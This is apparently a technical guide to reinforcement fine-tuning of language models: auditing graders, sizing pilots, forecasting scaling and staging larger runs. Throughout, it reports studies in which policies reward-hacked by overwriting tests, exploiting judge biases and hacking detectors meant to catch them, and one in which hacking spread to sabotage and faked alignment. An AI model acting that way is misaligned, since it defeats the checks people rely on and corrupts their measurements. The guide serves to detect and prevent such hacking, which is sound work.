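The proof covers methods that must work whatever the truth turns out to be. Someone who reads the answers can usually rule out some possibilities. An expert, for example, knows that "{" is not a solution to a maths problem, which rules out the version of the task in which it is right. Moya and colleagues accept that such outside knowledge can make detection possible, so their result is a reason to bring in knowledge about the task, through labels, a stricter test or a reader who understands it.

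A simple formula shows how labels complete the picture. If p is the share of answers that the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

$$\text{accepted right answers} = p(1-q)$$

The log gives p, the share of answers the grader accepts. The team can estimate q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, by labeling a random sample of them. Suppose, for illustration, that p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and right then falls from 40% to 36%, although the reward curve rises by 10 points. If the grader also rejects right answers, the team has to label some rejected answers too and add the estimated share of all answers that are right but rejected.

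In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. At 10%, accuracy and reward both improved. At 50%, accuracy fell from the beginning. At 30%, accuracy improved and then declined, so a pilot that ended near the peak would have looked like a success. These thresholds are specific to their artificial task, but the rise and fall at 30% is a good reason to label answers from more than one checkpoint.

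### Using labels to correct training

Moya and colleagues also use labels to steer the policy away from accepted errors during training. Let g be the weight change that raises the grader's acceptance rate fastest, and h the change that most increases the probability of wrong answers that experts have found among the accepted ones. Moving against h would make those answers rarer, but it might also slow learning. The correction therefore removes the part of h that lies along g:

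$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{g \cdot g}\,g\right)$$

The training algorithm adds u to its normal update, and λ sets the strength of u. Because u is at right angles to g, it doesn't change the immediate growth of the acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so any probability that u takes from the wrong ones goes to the right ones.

On the digit task, uncorrected training ended at 2.2% accuracy on test prompts. The correction raised this to 97.2% when the researchers labelled every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they labelled a random quarter of them.

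The method's guarantee assumes exact calculations, a grader that never rejects right answers, and labels that cover all the accepted errors. In a real run, a small sample of labels gives a noisy estimate of h, and the direction that helps can change as the policy changes. Labelling can also be expensive. If the grader accepts half of 12,000 answers, labelling a quarter of the accepted ones at $5 each would cost $7,500. The method also needs access to the weight updates, which hosted services such as OpenAI's don't provide. Most teams will get more from using their labels to measure the problem and then repairing the grader.

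### How long a pilot has to run

A pilot can reveal an exploit only if it runs long enough for the policy to find the exploit and use it often. Several experiments suggest roughly how long that takes, though most of the figures come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, but its code could replace the function that ran the tests. The untrained model did this, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, the model learned to do it after about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models did it on 79% of evaluation problems.

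*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026) also let the policy overwrite its tests. As noted earlier, a few contaminated fine-tuning examples led some models to hack within 100 steps. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of answers. Removing fine-tuning examples that failed the true test, and not just those that failed the faulty one, prevented the models from inheriting the behaviour.

Xuekang Wang and colleagues (2026) planted eight biases in model judges to see how quickly a policy would exploit them. The policy took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two. It took longer to exploit biases less closely connected with the task.

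Helff and colleagues trained two identical models on the logic task with different graders. One grader checked only the labels. The other renamed the objects in the examples before applying the model's answer, so a real rule still worked but a list of labels failed. For the model trained with the label checker, a gap between the two graders' scores appeared about 250 steps into training and reached 3.5 points on a ten-point scale by step 500. For the model trained with the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

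| Experiment | What the grader accepted | Steps until hacking appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Code that replaced the test function | 80–100 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after contaminated fine-tuning | Code that overwrote the tests | Under 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly empty answers | Up to about 170 |
| Helff and colleagues | Labels instead of a rule | About 250 |
| Huang and colleagues | Single characters and gibberish | About 450 |
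| Xuekang Wang and colleagues | Answers that suited a planted bias | 68–478, or never |

A 20-step job like the one in OpenAI's log would probably have ended before any of these exploits became visible. But the number of answers per step varies between jobs. Each step in *Steering RL Training* used 256 answers, so the policy generated at least 20,000 answers before hacking took over. Teams should report both the number of steps and the number of answers.

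The earlier model of a spreading phrase helps to explain the range. The ratio of exploits to honest answers doubles at regular intervals, so an exploit that starts at share x needs

$$\log_2\frac{1-x}{x}$$

doublings to reach half of all answers. That is 6.6 doublings from 1% and 13.3 from 0.01%, so an exploit that is a hundred times rarer takes only about twice as long. In practice it may take longer still, because the policy has to stumble on the trick first. In a pilot of 4,800 answers, a trick that the model tries once in 10,000 answers has only a 38% chance of appearing at all.

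Hacking attempts can also stop and later resume. Gupta and Joshi report that Wu and Tang (2026) gave policies access to the program that evaluated them. Early attempts to change the program failed and the attempts stopped for a while, but later ones succeeded. This happened most readily when honest answers earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems. The team should therefore log failed attempts as well as successful ones, and should not end the pilot early because attempts drop.

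Wu and Tang could track the hacking through a pattern in the model's internal activity. When they reduced the advantage of answers that showed this pattern, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell to 24.9% and it solved 12.0% of the problems. That is a large improvement, but a model that cheats on a quarter of its answers still isn't fit for use.

### Designing the long run

The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of steps. If the policy memorises a small, easy dataset, its legitimate answers all get full marks and an exploit can't earn more. The long run should include many prompts that the model rarely solves, even though they are a poor choice for training a model that people will use.

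The team can include some prompts that have no acceptable answer. For example, it could pair a question about Copernicus with a reference explanation from an unrelated document. No honest answer should then earn a high score, so any answer that does is an exploit, and nobody has to label it. These prompts belong in the validation set, where the team can detect cheating without rewarding it. They also need careful wording, because a model may simply be confused about what it should do. *Steering RL Training* avoided tasks with deliberately wrong tests for this reason.

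A related test is to change something in the prompt and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. For Copernicus, the team could add a sentence to the policy saying that data is encrypted in transit, which changes the right verdict from "needs review" to "yes". A model that has memorised the question, or learned that "needs review" usually scores well, will give the old verdict.

The pilot should log the scores from any stricter grader or hacking detector but leave them out of the training reward, so that training doesn't reward the policy for fooling these checks. In *Steering RL Training*, some policies learned to exploit the detectors that penalised them.

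A single pilot may also succeed by luck. Five of the ten runs Li and colleagues did on one dataset collapsed. At that rate, one pilot would have a 50% chance of missing the problem, and three pilots with different random choices would have a 12.5% chance.

A 478-step run on a hosted service costs about $10,200, going by OpenAI's log, whereas each 200-step run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four GPUs. A team can therefore rehearse with a small open model and fix any exploit the model finds. Finding no exploit is less informative, because a stronger model may find one that the small model can't. Results also vary between models of similar size. In the study by Khalifa and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking after the same fine-tuning that led two Qwen models to hack.

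A pilot of about 500 steps would have been long enough to expose most of the cases in the table. If a pilot of that length shows no exploit, one could still appear later. The judge could also have flaws that the policy hasn't exploited, as it did with the two planted biases that the policy never used.

### Control runs

A pilot can improve accuracy for reasons mostly unrelated to the grader's verdicts. The model may have learned to use the required format, or training may have strengthened an ability it already had. A control run tests this by training the same model on the same prompts with scores that contain no information about correctness.

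The scores can be random, or they can depend only on format, so that any Copernicus answer with valid fields and one of the three permitted verdicts gets 1. If the format-only run raises accuracy from 60% to 68% and the real grader raises it to 70% (invented figures), grading the content has added only 2 percentage points. The team might then get most of the benefit from a better prompt.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the experiment mentioned earlier, random scores improved a Qwen model's maths results about three-quarters as much as correct scores did. *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2026) reports the experiment, and Gupta and Joshi summarise three competing explanations for the result.

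Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to ratio clipping, which they think amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) attributes it to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. On a clean benchmark, only correct scores produced stable gains. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) argues that the effect of clipping is too weak to explain the result and that the strength of the original model matters more. Its evidence includes gains from random scores in models outside the Qwen family, where Shao and colleagues had seen little or no gain.

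The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they may not all explain the same effect. Contamination seems the most important concern for a pilot, because the gains from random scores also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. A private test set written after the model's release avoids most of this risk, but a control run still helps separate better content from better formatting.

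Control runs cost about as much as the short run, minus the fees for the judge. They are most worthwhile when the measured gain is small or when many of the untrained model's answers fail because of their format.

### OpenAI's medical pilot

OpenAI's guide to model graders, the source of the medical rubrics discussed earlier, documents a complete pilot with its mistakes. The developers used 100 training prompts and 100 test prompts, and they tried three graders:

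| Grader | What the run showed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match and text similarity | Reward stayed flat | Replaced it with a GPT-4.1 judge |
| Judge that added up points | Reward rose as answers became padded | Wrote stricter levels, reduced the weight of wording and added contrasting examples |
| Judge that chose one of six levels | Score about 5 points higher on test prompts | Nothing further, but recommended rechecking some reference answers |

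The second run was a useful failure because the developers read the high-scoring answers, noticed the padding and used those answers to design the next grader. OpenAI recommends a small run for this purpose before scaling up.

The evidence for the final grader is weaker. OpenAI tested the trained model three times on the same 100 prompts, and it averaged 0.719, compared with 0.667 for the untrained o4-mini. All three of its scores were higher than any of the untrained model's. But the larger o3 model, also not trained for the task, scored between 0.649 and 0.714 in its three tests, so chance alone can change a model's score by more than the 0.052 gain.

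The training judge also supplied these scores. During development, OpenAI used o3 instead of medical experts to check whether the judge ranked answers sensibly. According to the guide, a production system would need expert review. Without that review, the gain could reflect either better medical answers or a better fit to the judge's preferences.

The guide then offers a distribution of individual scores as evidence of stronger medical reasoning. Those scores appear to come from the old text-similarity grader. Several have far more than the three decimal places the judge was told to use. One long answer that contains the reference, "acute rheumatic fever", scores exactly 0.85, which is what the text grader gives when an answer includes every reference word but isn't identical. By this measure, the trained model had 39 of 100 answers in the top two of ten score bands, and the untrained model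 had 46. The lower text scores don't prove that the answers got worse, since a good synonym also scores badly, but the distribution can't support OpenAI's conclusion. Logging the grader's name with every score would have prevented the mix-up.

Two other results would have been worth investigating before a larger run. The trained model used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer, up from 424, which makes it much more expensive to operate. It and o3 also both scored 0 on some prompts. OpenAI suspects errors in the reference answers, which the developers had not checked, and advises having an expert relabel them before paying for more training.

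### From symptoms to next checks

The same curve can have several causes, so the next step is usually a cheap check that separates them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward stays flat | Too few groups with differing scores, or a grader that can't rank the answers | Count groups with identical scores; compare the grader's ranking with an expert's |
| Reward jumps within a few steps | Format learned, or an exploit found | Read the newly accepted answers; compare with a format-only run |
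| Training reward rises, validation reward doesn't | Memorised prompts, an exploit limited to them, or too few validation answers | Enlarge the validation set; label accepted training answers |
| Both rewards rise, trusted accuracy doesn't | An exploit that works on all prompts, or a rubric that measures the wrong thing | Stop and look for features that newly accepted wrong answers share |
| Rewards stay flat, trusted accuracy rises | The grader rejects improved answers | Label rejected answers from the latest checkpoint |
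| One sub-score rises while another falls | The formula rewards the easier part | Recalculate saved scores with a stricter formula |
| Answers become very short or alike | A stock phrase that the grader accepts | Submit the phrase alone on unrelated prompts |
| Visible answers grow longer | Useful detail, or padding | Remove the extra text and grade again |
| Answers go missing or errors increase | Length limit, invalid format or a grader fault | Grade the saved answers outside the service |
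| Hacking attempts become rarer | The policy has given up, perhaps temporarily | Continue the run and keep logging attempts |
| A control run improves as much | Formatting, existing ability or a contaminated test | Test on new, private prompts |

If the team changes the grader after a check, the next pilot should start from the model as it was before reinforcement fine-tuning. A policy that has learned an exploit may keep using it after the grader stops rewarding it, and the team could not tell whether the repair had failed or the exploit was left over from the earlier pilot.

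## Scaling training in stages after the pilot

If a pilot improves accuracy without exposing an exploit, the team can consider a larger run. The team then needs to know how much further training is likely to improve accuracy, and whether the grader will still be accurate once the policy has changed.

### Predicting a large run from a small one

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the score during training with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

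$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here R_C is the score after compute C, and R₀ is the score before training. A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Each curve applies to one model, one dataset and one set of training methods.

Suppose R₀ is 40%, A is 65%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.7 (invented values, though B is close to that of the largest run in the study):

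| GPU-hours | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 45.9% |
| 1,000 | 52.5% |
| 2,000 | 59.1% |
| 4,000 | 62.8% |
| 10,000 | 64.5% |

Going from 1,000 to 4,000 hours adds about 10 points. The next 6,000 hours add less than 2, so a team might reasonably stop at 4,000.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the scores in the second half followed it closely. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and correctly predicted the scores up to 45,000 hours.

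Each score was averaged over 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers per problem. The fitted ceiling for the largest run was 64.5%, and it changed by only one point when the researchers fitted a different part of the data. A power law, the curve usually used to predict a model's initial training, gave a ceiling of 100% for the same run. Repeating a smaller run three times changed the ceiling by up to 1.5 points, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

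These forecasts reached only two to three times beyond the data. A short run can't support a much longer forecast, because the early part of the curve says little about the ceiling. When C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

$$R_C - R_0 \approx \frac{A - R_0}{C_{mid}^B}\,C^B$$

so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. In the example, a ceiling of 90% with a midpoint of 1,503 hours gives almost the same scores as the original curve at first. After 400 hours the two differ by less than half a point, but after 10,000 they differ by 24 points. The data have to extend past the point where the curve begins to flatten.

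Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting the curve, because the score rises quickly and less predictably during that period. That is about 1,000 steps of 768 answers each, or 64 times the 12,000 rollouts in the earlier example, and most RFT projects never get that far. It is also roughly one pass through their 53,000 problems, so the curve might settle sooner with a smaller dataset, but they didn't test this.

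The forecast also fails if training becomes unstable. The researchers' original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers had hit the length limit. A method that looks better in a short run can also level off at a lower score. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to higher scores later. A team testing two settings in a pilot should therefore compare the shapes of the training curves as well as the final scores.

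### Forecasts at 10 and 100 times the compute

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested forecasts that extrapolated much further, but for agents that play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, instead of language models. They measured performance with an Elo rating, as in chess. Two agents separately play the same game instances, and the agent with the higher score wins each instance. The researchers fitted a straight line to the rating against the logarithm of compute, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times the largest compute used for the fit.

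| Game | Compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 points |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 points |

An error of +11.3 points means an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one 61.3% of the time instead of 50%. Both forecasts for 100 times the compute were too optimistic.

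Forecasts of the raw game score were much worse, especially in Craftax. One reason may be that agents change strategy. In Craftax, they first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting when they learned to enter a dungeon with greater rewards. During this change, a smaller model temporarily overtook a larger one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that predictable scaling may not exist for every task. A language model that discovers an exploit also changes strategy, and its earlier scores don't predict the discovery.

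### Smooth forecasts from a flawed grader

A scaling curve predicts the grader's score, which can differ from the share of right answers. If the grader's errors are random, the earlier formula for the average score (f + Jp) relates the two. For a grader with a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, a true ceiling of 80% appears as 73%.

Khatri and colleagues graded maths answers with automatic tools such as Math-Verify, which sometimes rejects right answers. Their ceiling of 64.5% therefore applies to accepted answers. This doesn't weaken their comparison of training methods much, as long as the error rates stay about the same.

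If the grader has an exploitable error, the forecast can predict the score accurately and still be useless. In the earlier example of a phrase that the grader always accepts, suppose the use of the phrase doubles every 50 steps (again an invented figure). A sigmoid that rises from 40% to 100%, with its midpoint at step 331 and a B of 4.6, stays within about 3 points of the average score for 600 steps. Yet by step 500 only 4% of the answers are right. A good fit shows that the score changes regularly, which can happen when an exploit spreads as well as when the model learns.

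Held-out prompts don't solve this problem if the same grader scores them. Even with a sound grader, they may be too similar to the training prompts to show whether gains carry over to other tasks. When Khatri and colleagues used fewer prompts per step, the score on held-out problems kept rising after progress on other benchmarks had stalled. A team scaling up training therefore needs trusted labels and a test from outside the dataset as well as the curve.

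Gupta and Joshi cite a related theoretical result about sampling many answers and using an imperfect grader to pick one. The accuracy this method can reach depends on how the grader behaves at its strictest settings, where it accepts almost no wrong answers. Measurements made with little compute can't predict that accuracy.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Before RLVR became common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the gap between measured and true scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring human preferences accurately would have required too many labels, so they treated the scores of another, "gold" reward model as the truth.

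As the policy was optimised against the ordinary reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone when d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. In terms of the KL divergence itself, the policy loses everything it gained by the time it has moved 7.4 times as far as at the peak.

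*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, finding the same rise and fall. The formula fitted those results too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so teams shouldn't rely heavily on the formula's exact form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data in the original study but found no clear law for its effect. A team therefore can't use their results to estimate how many labels would postpone the peak.

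A team also can't locate the peak without trusted scores, because α and β come from fitting the formula to gold scores. The formula is most useful as a warning that early improvement doesn't guarantee later improvement.

A decline can occur with RFT graders but isn't inevitable. In Zhang's experiment with weak unit tests, the share of suspect programs didn't grow during training. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the only grader was a reward model for individual reasoning steps.

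### Why the pilot's audit goes out of date

An audit measures the grader's error rates on answers from one model at one time. In the earlier example, the grader was Qwen2.5-72B, which rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. These true negative rates (1 minus the false positive rate) come from *Variation in Verification* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), who had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key.

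The researchers found that weaker models make more superficial errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which leaves fewer signs of error for the judge to detect.

The drop means that J was at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one, even if the judge accepted every right answer. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can fall even when J drops. Suppose the weaker model is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 80% (invented figures). The wrong share then falls from 32% to 17% because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, although the judge is much worse at catching them. A team should therefore track J as well as the wrong share.

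A more capable judge may not help much. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank on answers from strong models because both missed many errors. Comparing answers with a reliable key should be easier than judging them without one, so graders with a key may be more accurate on these answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, while Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed single policies through training, including the medical one described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the same answers as the judge. The researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check and counted a credit as wrong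 only if all three panel models rejected it.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, 39% of the first new credits were already wrong, even though agreement was 83%. Agreement covers all the judge's verdicts, including many on criteria that the policy never learned to meet. New credits show what training is adding, so labeling them is more useful. The medical result was nearly the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

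The kinds of mistakes hardly changed during training. In about a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in most of the rest it accepted a related but different claim. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. A team can therefore use the pilot to decide which repairs to make, such as splitting a criterion that requires two facts into two criteria.

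Judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers even to those of the model trained with the better judge. An incomplete rubric may explain this. About 90% of its weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, those judges rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

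Grading can deteriorate even faster if the policy supplies its own answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the majority answer in each group as the key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The last checkpoint is often not the best one, and the training reward may not show this. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, however, the score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, where the reward was highest, the model had lost a quarter of its gain on the benchmark.

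It is better to choose a checkpoint by trusted labels, but the team does not need to label every saved checkpoint. If the last checkpoint is worse than the one halfway through training, the team can label those around the halfway point. If it is better, the best checkpoint is probably in the second half.

Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the improvement. If five checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 60% and each is tested on 200 separately sampled prompts, the highest measured accuracy will be about 4 points too high on average. Using the same prompts for all five makes the comparison fairer, but the winner may still be a checkpoint that happens to suit those prompts. The team should therefore test the winner on new prompts before reporting its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, along with the grader's error rates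 at the start and end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to find the peak without labels. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The difference Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing the rubric. In each of the four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The team can use Δ to choose which checkpoints to label first, but not to detect a bad rubric. Computing Δ requires access to the policy's token probabilities.

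### Misconduct beyond the training task

A model that learns to cheat a grader may also behave badly elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

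Ordinary safety training on chat prompts improved the model's behaviour in chats, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks, where the model acts through software tools, so a team that tested only chats would have missed it. Three remedies stopped the wider misconduct: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third remedy, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to misconduct elsewhere.

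The researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary projects. A Copernicus model that pads its explanations may never do anything worse. But if the model tampered with tests or deceived the grader during a run, good accuracy on the task isn't enough to clear a checkpoint for use. The team should also test the model's behaviour in the settings where it will work, with any tools it will have.

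### A staged plan

Growing the run in stages limits how much compute a team can lose between checks. If each stage brings total compute to g times the previous total, then by the end of a stage, the compute used since the last check is (g − 1)/g of the total. That is 50% when g is 2, 67% when g is 3 and 90% when g is 10.

A factor of 2 or 3 also stays close to the range that Khatri and colleagues tested. The hypothetical plan below starts with a pilot of 500 steps, each with ten prompts and eight answers per prompt. Each later stage continues from the previous one and triples the total number of answers. Costs use the rates in OpenAI's log.

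| Stage | Total answers | Total computing cost | New computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 40,000 | $1,675 | $1,675 |
| 1 | 120,000 | $5,025 | $3,350 |
| 2 | 360,000 | $15,075 | $10,050 |
| 3 | 1,080,000 | $45,225 | $30,150 |

At each gate, experts label 200 new accepted answers from the latest checkpoint, each to a different prompt, plus its answers to 200 fixed test prompts. At $5 per answer, this costs $2,000, which is 60% of the new computing cost in stage 1 but only 7% in stage 3. Checking for false negatives or recalculating J also requires labeling a sample of rejected answers.

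The thresholds below are invented too. They assume that 10% of accepted answers were wrong in the pilot.

| Check | Continue if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score on held-out prompts | Within 3 points of the forecast | Further away in either direction |
| 200 newly accepted answers | At most 30 are wrong | More than 30 are wrong |
| Accuracy on the fixed test prompts | It has risen, or is steady near a forecast ceiling | It has fallen by more than chance explains |
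| Repeated tricks | None works on three unrelated prompts | One does |
| Tests outside the task | No clear decline | Any clear decline or serious misconduct |

With a limit of 30, the team has about a 1% chance of pausing unnecessarily if the true share of wrong answers is still 10%. If the share has doubled to 20%, the team has about a 5% chance of failing to pause. A smaller sample would make one or both mistakes more likely.

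A score well above the forecast is also a reason to pause, since the model may have found a way to exploit the grader. If the labels show that the improvement is real, the team can fit a new curve and continue.

The gates are too far apart to catch every exploit on their own. Stage 1 adds 1,000 steps to the pilot's 500. An exploit that doubles relative to honest answers every 50 steps can double 20 times before the next gate, enough to grow from one answer in a million to half of all answers. Someone should read high-scoring answers every 100 steps or so, as in the pilot. Automatic review may help select them. Xuekang Wang and colleagues, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), built an auditing agent for this purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six hacked runs, but six runs are too few to justify relying on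 it alone.

The team should write down the thresholds, the results and the reason for each decision. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs, which would require a more formal argument for the largest models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

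### Repairing the grader or restarting

During a pause, the team stops updating the policy and samples more answers from the latest checkpoint to find the cause. What it does next depends on what the labels show:

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| The score missed the forecast, but labels show no new grading errors | Check for technical faults, fit a new curve and continue |
| The grader misses more errors, but they have nothing in common | Improve the grader, repeat the audit and continue from the best checkpoint |
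| The policy repeats an exploit | Repair the grader and return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, or to the start |
| The grader follows the rubric, but experts prefer earlier answers | Rewrite the rubric and run a new pilot from the original model |
| The model misbehaves outside the task | Discard the affected checkpoints and restart after the repair |

Restarting training with the repaired grader often takes less compute than training the exploit out of the existing policy, probably because the exploit fades more slowly than it spread. In the simple model, the phrase had an advantage of 0.6 over honest attempts before the repair. Afterwards it scores 0, and honest attempts have an advantage of only 0.4, so each halving of the exploit takes 1.5 times as long as each doubling did. If the phrase took 350 steps to spread from 1% to 56% of answers, reducing it to 1% again would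 take another 525. On a harder task where honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, the factor is 9 instead of 1.5.

Recovery can be even slower with GRPO, because many groups no longer provide a training signal. If 91% of answers contain the phrase and 40% of the others are right, about 75% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so the repaired grader gives all eight answers a 0.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint avoids repeating most of the training, but only if the exploit is still rare there. To check, the team can sample several thousand answers from that checkpoint and search them for the exploit, which requires no expert labels if the exploit is easy to recognise. If the exploit is already more common than in the original model, the original is the safer starting point.

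Scores from a new grader also aren't directly comparable with earlier scores. Suppose the old grader gives a checkpoint 72% and the new one gives the same checkpoint 66%. A chart that joins the two series would show a decline even though the model hasn't become worse. Both graders should score the same saved answers from several checkpoints. The team can then redraw the earlier part of the curve with the new scores and use the revised curve for the next forecast.

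The repaired grader needs its own audit, search for exploits and short pilot before the run resumes at full size. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the judge in Li and colleagues' experiment cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42. The remaining false positives are a reason to keep the next stage small, even if compute for a larger one is available.
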